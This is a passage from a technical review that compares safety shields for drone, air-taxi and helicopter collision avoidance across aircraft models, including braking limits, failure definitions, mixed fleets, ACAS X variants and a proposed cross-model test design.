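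A third version takes its limits from *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which also bases its drone on the MK30 but lets it stop completely and gives it a braking rate of only 1.02 m/s². The table applies each braking rate in one-second steps.

| Minimum speed | Braking each second | Latest safe start | Smallest separation if it starts 11 s out |
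|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m/s | 2.57 m/s | 11 s | 106 m |
| 0 m/s | 1.02 m/s | 14 s | 63 m |
| 15 m/s | 2.57 m/s | 26 s | 42 m |

The first two rows are models of the same commercial drone, taken from two studies that share an author. A shield tuned on one model would allow an NMAC on the other.

For the drone in the last row, a better trigger time is not enough. Twenty-six seconds before the crossing, the two drones are 735 m apart, but the policy Zongo and Wei use receives only traffic within 500 m, a distance the drones reach less than 18 seconds before the crossing. If the slower-reacting drone started braking 17 seconds before the crossing, it would pass about 66 m from the other. No shield using that input could keep the drones far enough apart by braking this one alone, although the other drone could help by speeding up.

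An observation filter would not solve this either. At the setting that worked well for Zongo and Wei, the filter makes the intruder in a crossing like this appear 119 m closer than reported. These two drones close at 28 m/s, so a policy that reacts at a fixed apparent distance would start about four seconds earlier. That covers the extra three seconds needed by the drone with weak brakes, but it is far less than the extra fifteen needed by the one that cannot fly slowly.

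In an encounter between two aircraft, an 11-second trigger time is still safe for a drone that brakes harder or flies more slowly than the model assumes. Whether the guarantee also holds for a different intruder depends on what the shield assumes about it. If the shield assumes only a limit on how sharply the intruder can turn, the guarantee covers a less agile intruder but not a more agile one. If the shield relies on the intruder to help avoid a collision, a less agile intruder can break the guarantee.

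### Air taxis with the filter switched on

Choi and colleagues applied their layered method to both quadrotors and air taxis, a rare case of one shield design being used on two aircraft models. In the quadrotor simulations, the filter kept drones at least 0.5 m apart under all nine ways of training the policy, over 100 episodes each, except when drones started too close together.

The air taxis did not do as well. Choi and colleagues simulated eight routes merging into one corridor and two corridors crossing, with 25 random episodes for each policy. Two taxis less than 1,500 ft (457 m) apart count as a near collision. The table gives the share of the recorded data with near collisions and the share in which a taxi had several others inside the potential conflict range, where the pairwise guarantee can fail.

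| | Trained without the filter | Trained with the filter, no penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: near collisions | 0.055% | 0.042% | 0.021% |
| Merge: several taxis in range | 2.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| Merge: average travel time | 676 s | 618 s | 451 s |
| Crossing: near collisions | 0.058% | 0.129% | 0.056% |
| Crossing: several taxis in range | 2.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Crossing: average travel time | 987 s | 781 s | 661 s |

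The safety filter was almost certainly on in every test, including those in the left-hand column. The project page, *Layered-Safe-MARL* (2025), labels that baseline "safety filtered" in both scenarios, and the Choi and colleagues poster has the same label beside the merging results. The column is easy to misread as a run without the filter because the paper describes the policies by how they were trained. The table compares three ways of training a policy to work under one filter. Without an unfiltered run, the results don't show how many near collisions the filter prevented for air taxis, only that it did not prevent all of them.

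Training with the filter but without the penalty for crowding helped with quadrotors but not with air taxis. With quadrotors, it cut the share of data with several aircraft in range from 8.7 to 5.3 per cent in the layout used for training, and also reduced it in the other two layouts. With air taxis, it raised that share in both scenarios, and at the crossing it led to more than twice as many near collisions as training without the filter.

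One possible reason is that the policy learned to fly more directly and rely on the filter to resolve the resulting conflicts, as its shorter travel times suggest. That can work for a quadrotor because it can stop, but an air taxi can't, and the filter deals with only one neighbour at a time. However, the layouts and the number of vehicles changed along with the aircraft model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

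The near-collision figures are also based on very little data. If each percentage is a share of vehicle-seconds and every taxi flew for the average travel time, the full method's 0.021 per cent amounts to about 19 vehicle-seconds over all 25 merging episodes. A single pair of taxis that stayed too close for ten seconds would account for that total.

At the crossing, the same calculation gives about 229 vehicle-seconds in near collisions for the policy trained without the filter, 403 for the one trained without the penalty and 148 for the full method. The full method spent about a third less time in near collisions than the policy trained without the filter because its flights were shorter, although their percentages in the table are almost equal, at 0.056 and 0.058 per cent. Choi and colleagues do not report how much the air taxi results varied between episodes. One or two bad episodes could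 have produced the 0.129 per cent, so the reversal should be checked in a larger test before anyone relies on it.

### What counts as a failure

Suppose a reader wanted to rank these shields by their failure rates. The studies don't count the same event.

| Aircraft | Failure distance | Time to fly that distance | Time between decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' airliners | 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) | about 25 s | 12 s |
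| Choi and colleagues' air taxis | 1,500 ft (457 m) | 8 s | 1 s |
| Zongo and Wei's drones | 100 m | 5 s | 1 s |
| Choi and colleagues' quadrotors | 0.5 m | 1 s | 0.1 s |

The times assume each study's normal speed, and 800 km/h for the airliners. An airliner that breaks the 3-mile limit may still be able to avoid a collision. An air taxi 457 m from another has less time, and a drone within 100 m of another has even less. "Conflict" or "failure" therefore means a breach of air traffic control spacing in one study and a narrow escape in another.

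The distance that defines a failure also directly affects the failure count. In random level traffic where all aircraft fly straight, the number of pairs that pass within a given distance grows in proportion to that distance, and the time they spend within it grows with its square. Moving the limit from 100 m to 457 m would therefore give about 4.6 times as many failures and 21 times as much time in failure, with no change in the traffic.

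These factors can't convert one study's rate into another's once a shield is on, because a shield pushes close passes out to just beyond its own limit. An air taxi shield set at 457 m might leave almost no passes under 100 m, or the few passes inside 457 m that it fails to prevent might all be very close.

The units differ as well. Guo and colleagues report how many aircraft out of about 30 crossed a sector without a conflict, Choi and colleagues report a share of recorded data, and Zongo and Wei report NMACs per episode with about 65 drones. A risk ratio removes some of these differences because its numerator and denominator use the same distance and the same traffic, but the distance still affects difficulty. The drone that cannot fly slower than 15 m/s passes at 42 m if it starts 11 seconds out, which is a failure under a 100 m rule and a success under a 30 m rule.

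The simplest remedy is to publish the distribution of the smallest separation in each encounter. Readers can then apply their own failure distance and see how much margin a shield has when it meets its target.

### Mixed fleets

So far each simulation has contained one type of aircraft, but real low-altitude traffic will mix types. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets* simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each on four routes over a suburb of Dallas. Each company trained its own policy and kept it private. The stronger drone, modelled on Google Wing's Hummingbird, could reach 44.9 m/s, change speed at 1.71 m/s² and detect traffic within 1,000 m. The weaker one was the MK30 version that brakes at 1.02 m/s², with a top speed of 30.1 m/s and a detection range of 750 m.

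The table gives NMACs per episode over 300 episodes. An NMAC occurs when two drones pass within 100 m of each other, after which the simulator removes both.

| Policies | Both companies fly the strong drone | One company flies the weak drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules for both | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Learned policies for both | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Learned for one, rules for the other | 0.14 | 0.006 |

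When one company switched to the weaker drone and the rules stayed the same, NMACs rose by 45 per cent. NMACs did not rise under the learned policies, which the researchers retrained for the new mix. The fall from 0.30 to 0.22, or from about 90 NMACs to 66, could be chance. These results support the view that findings are specific to the aircraft tested, since the design that did not adapt got worse.

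Most of the remaining NMACs between learned policies involved one drone from each company. With mixed aircraft, there were 0.15 NMACs per episode between companies and 0.05 within them. The difference in aircraft cannot be the only cause, because the gap was wider with identical drones, at 0.26 between companies and 0.04 within them. Training the two policies separately seems to be the bigger problem. The company with the stronger drones also finished its deliveries sooner, in 7.2 minutes against 8.9, which the researchers interpret as a bias in the learned behaviour. Some of that difference may come from the weaker drone's lower speed and acceleration, which a run with each company flying alone would have tested.

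The study did not include a shield, but its set-up points to a problem for one. Choi and colleagues' cooperative filter works only if each aircraft has data on the other's limits. The drones in the fleet study broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed, but not how hard they can brake. If a shield assumed that an intruder could brake at 2.57 m/s² when it could manage only 1.02 m/s², the predicted separation in the crossing example would be 106 m and the actual separation 63 m.

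If someone maintained a register of aircraft performance limits, a filter could look up an intruder's limits from its broadcast identity. Without one, the filter must either assume that every intruder has limited ability to maneuver, and so act early in every encounter, or use the version that assumes the intruder will not help avoid a collision.

### A version of ACAS X for each class of aircraft

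The developers of ACAS X have built a new version whenever the aircraft differ enough, for reasons Katz and colleagues explained in 2022. ACAS Xa tells airline crews only to climb or descend, partly so that pilots who know TCAS need little retraining. Unmanned aircraft often have weaker performance, so ACAS Xu (for large ones) and ACAS sXu (for small ones) can also command turns. ACAS Xr is the version for helicopters and air taxis.

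Their simulations of a hovering helicopter show why the last version was needed. In encounters with a fixed-wing intruder, the risk ratio was 0.028 with climbs and descents, 0.172 with turns and 0.209 with speed changes. Speed changes were therefore close to turns, whereas for aircraft already cruising they had been at least six times worse. A hovering aircraft has to gain speed before a turn has any effect. In the simulation it had to accelerate to 30 knots at a sixteenth of a g, which takes about 25 seconds.

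Katz and colleagues' evidence that speed changes are a poor way to avoid collisions comes from aircraft that change speed at about 0.6 m/s². Zongo and Wei's drones change speed at four times that rate. Speed changes would not prevent a collision for either type of aircraft in a head-on encounter at one altitude, but in other encounters the size of the disadvantage may not carry over to the drones.

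The new versions of ACAS X keep the design method but change the manoeuvres, the assumed performance and the alert thresholds, and then go through validation again. The scope of the ACAS Xu standard, which GlobalSpec reproduces, lists hazard analysis, stress testing, and safety and operational validation, the same process its predecessors went through. For ACAS Xr, EUROCAE (2026) lists a separate performance standard, ED-354, that builds on the three earlier versions. In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a bill that would require the Federal Aviation Administration to work with a standards body to finish and publish a standard for ACAS Xr.

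Test crews have flown ACAS Xr on real helicopters. According to Aerospace America, NASA tested two software packages in about 60 scripted encounters between two Sikorsky helicopters off the Connecticut coast. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* covers the 33 encounters from October 2023 that involved ACAS Xr. One helicopter carried the system, and the other flew as the intruder without it.

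There were no NMACs, and the pilots followed every instruction. The lack of NMACs was close to guaranteed because, for safety, the planned paths kept the helicopters at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 ft) apart horizontally and 150 ft apart vertically, or 0.2 nautical miles apart at the same altitude. Both separations are outside the NMAC limits even if nobody reacts. The flights are more useful for the problems they revealed.

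Most problems occurred at low speed. With the configuration for crewed helicopters, pilots who flew the instructions by hand took an average of 2 seconds to begin responding at 90 knots and about 7 seconds at 20 knots, where ACAS X assumes 5. Speed was not the only factor, since the three manual responses under settings meant for airports and dense corridors took 6 or 7 seconds at 90 knots. The pilots were supposed to accelerate to at least 40 knots while following the instruction, but they received no voice alert to do so. In another low-speed encounter, a pilot climbed towards the intruder by mistake, and the helicopters lost well clear. Each average comes from only two or three responses, and the low-speed encounters were harder to set up, which added to the pilots' workload. Even so, tests on airliners would not have revealed the slow responses at 20 knots, because airliners don't fly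 at that speed.

In two encounters at cruise speed, the system issued instructions to climb, level off, and climb again, which the pilots said made it seem unreliable. A crossing encounter led to a 122-degree turn.

ACAS Xr's settings affected results as much as the aircraft did. For unmanned helicopters, the system uses a smaller protected area near airports and in dense air-taxi corridors than it does en route. The smaller area extends 1,500 ft horizontally instead of 4,000 ft and has no time threshold. With the same two helicopters at the same speed, the average horizontal miss distance was 1.8 nautical miles under the en-route setting and 0.09 under the other two. The vertical miss distance stayed above 500 ft on average in those cases. Pilots said the later alerts left no buffer for a slow or wrong response.

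The flights also show how one version can cover many aircraft. Software on the helicopter turned each instruction into a path using the manoeuvres assumed in ACAS Xr, a standard-rate turn (3 degrees per second) and a climb or descent of 500 ft per minute. Any aircraft that can reliably fly those manoeuvres gets roughly the separation predicted by the table. The developers are deliberately applying the one-way rule from the crossing example. They choose limits that the least capable aircraft in the class can meet, validate for those limits, and leave the extra agility of the other aircraft unused.

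### What a cross-model test should look like

No study here has tested the same shield on different aircraft models while keeping everything else fixed. *BVR Sim* has the closest design. It tests a frozen policy on five aircraft, with and without aircraft-specific controllers. A collision-avoidance study could use the same design.

The tester should freeze the policy and the shield's logic, and keep the traffic, routes and number of aircraft the same across aircraft models. A faster aircraft has less time to react if encounters start at the same distance, but it starts farther away if they begin with the same time left before closest pass. Running both setups would separate the effect of speed from the effect of agility.

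Tests should change one aircraft limit at a time, such as the minimum speed, braking rate, turn rate or response delay. Comparing a quadrotor with an air taxi changes all of them at once, along with the required separation. Each change needs four runs, one for each combination of whether the shield uses the new limit and whether the policy has trained with it.

| | Shield keeps the old limits | Shield has the new limits |
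|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the old aircraft | What happens if an operator simply copies the software | Whether updating the shield is enough |
| Policy trained on the new aircraft | Whether a good policy can hide a wrong shield | The best this design can do on the new aircraft |

Before any of these runs, a short calculation like the one in the crossing example can show whether the aircraft can detect an intruder early enough to avoid it. If it can't, a poor result is not evidence against the shield.

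For each aircraft, the report should include the results with no avoidance, the distribution of smallest separations, the infeasibility rate in the last seconds before each NMAC, and the failure distance in both metres and seconds of flight. As with groups of three, an offline planner could search each failed encounter for a manoeuvre that would have worked. A less manoeuvrable aircraft will have more encounters that no manoeuvre could resolve, and these should not count as shield failures.

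If shields are general methods, updating the limits for a new aircraft should recover most of the lost safety without retraining, and the ranking of shields should stay the same across aircraft. Zongo and Wei's comparison of the observation filter and the action filter would be a good first test. If the observation filter still does better on a drone that cannot fly below 15 m/s, that would support their broader claim. If the ranking changes, as the effect of training with the filter may have changed between quadrotors and air taxis, then each class of aircraft needs its own evidence, including on which kind of shield to use.
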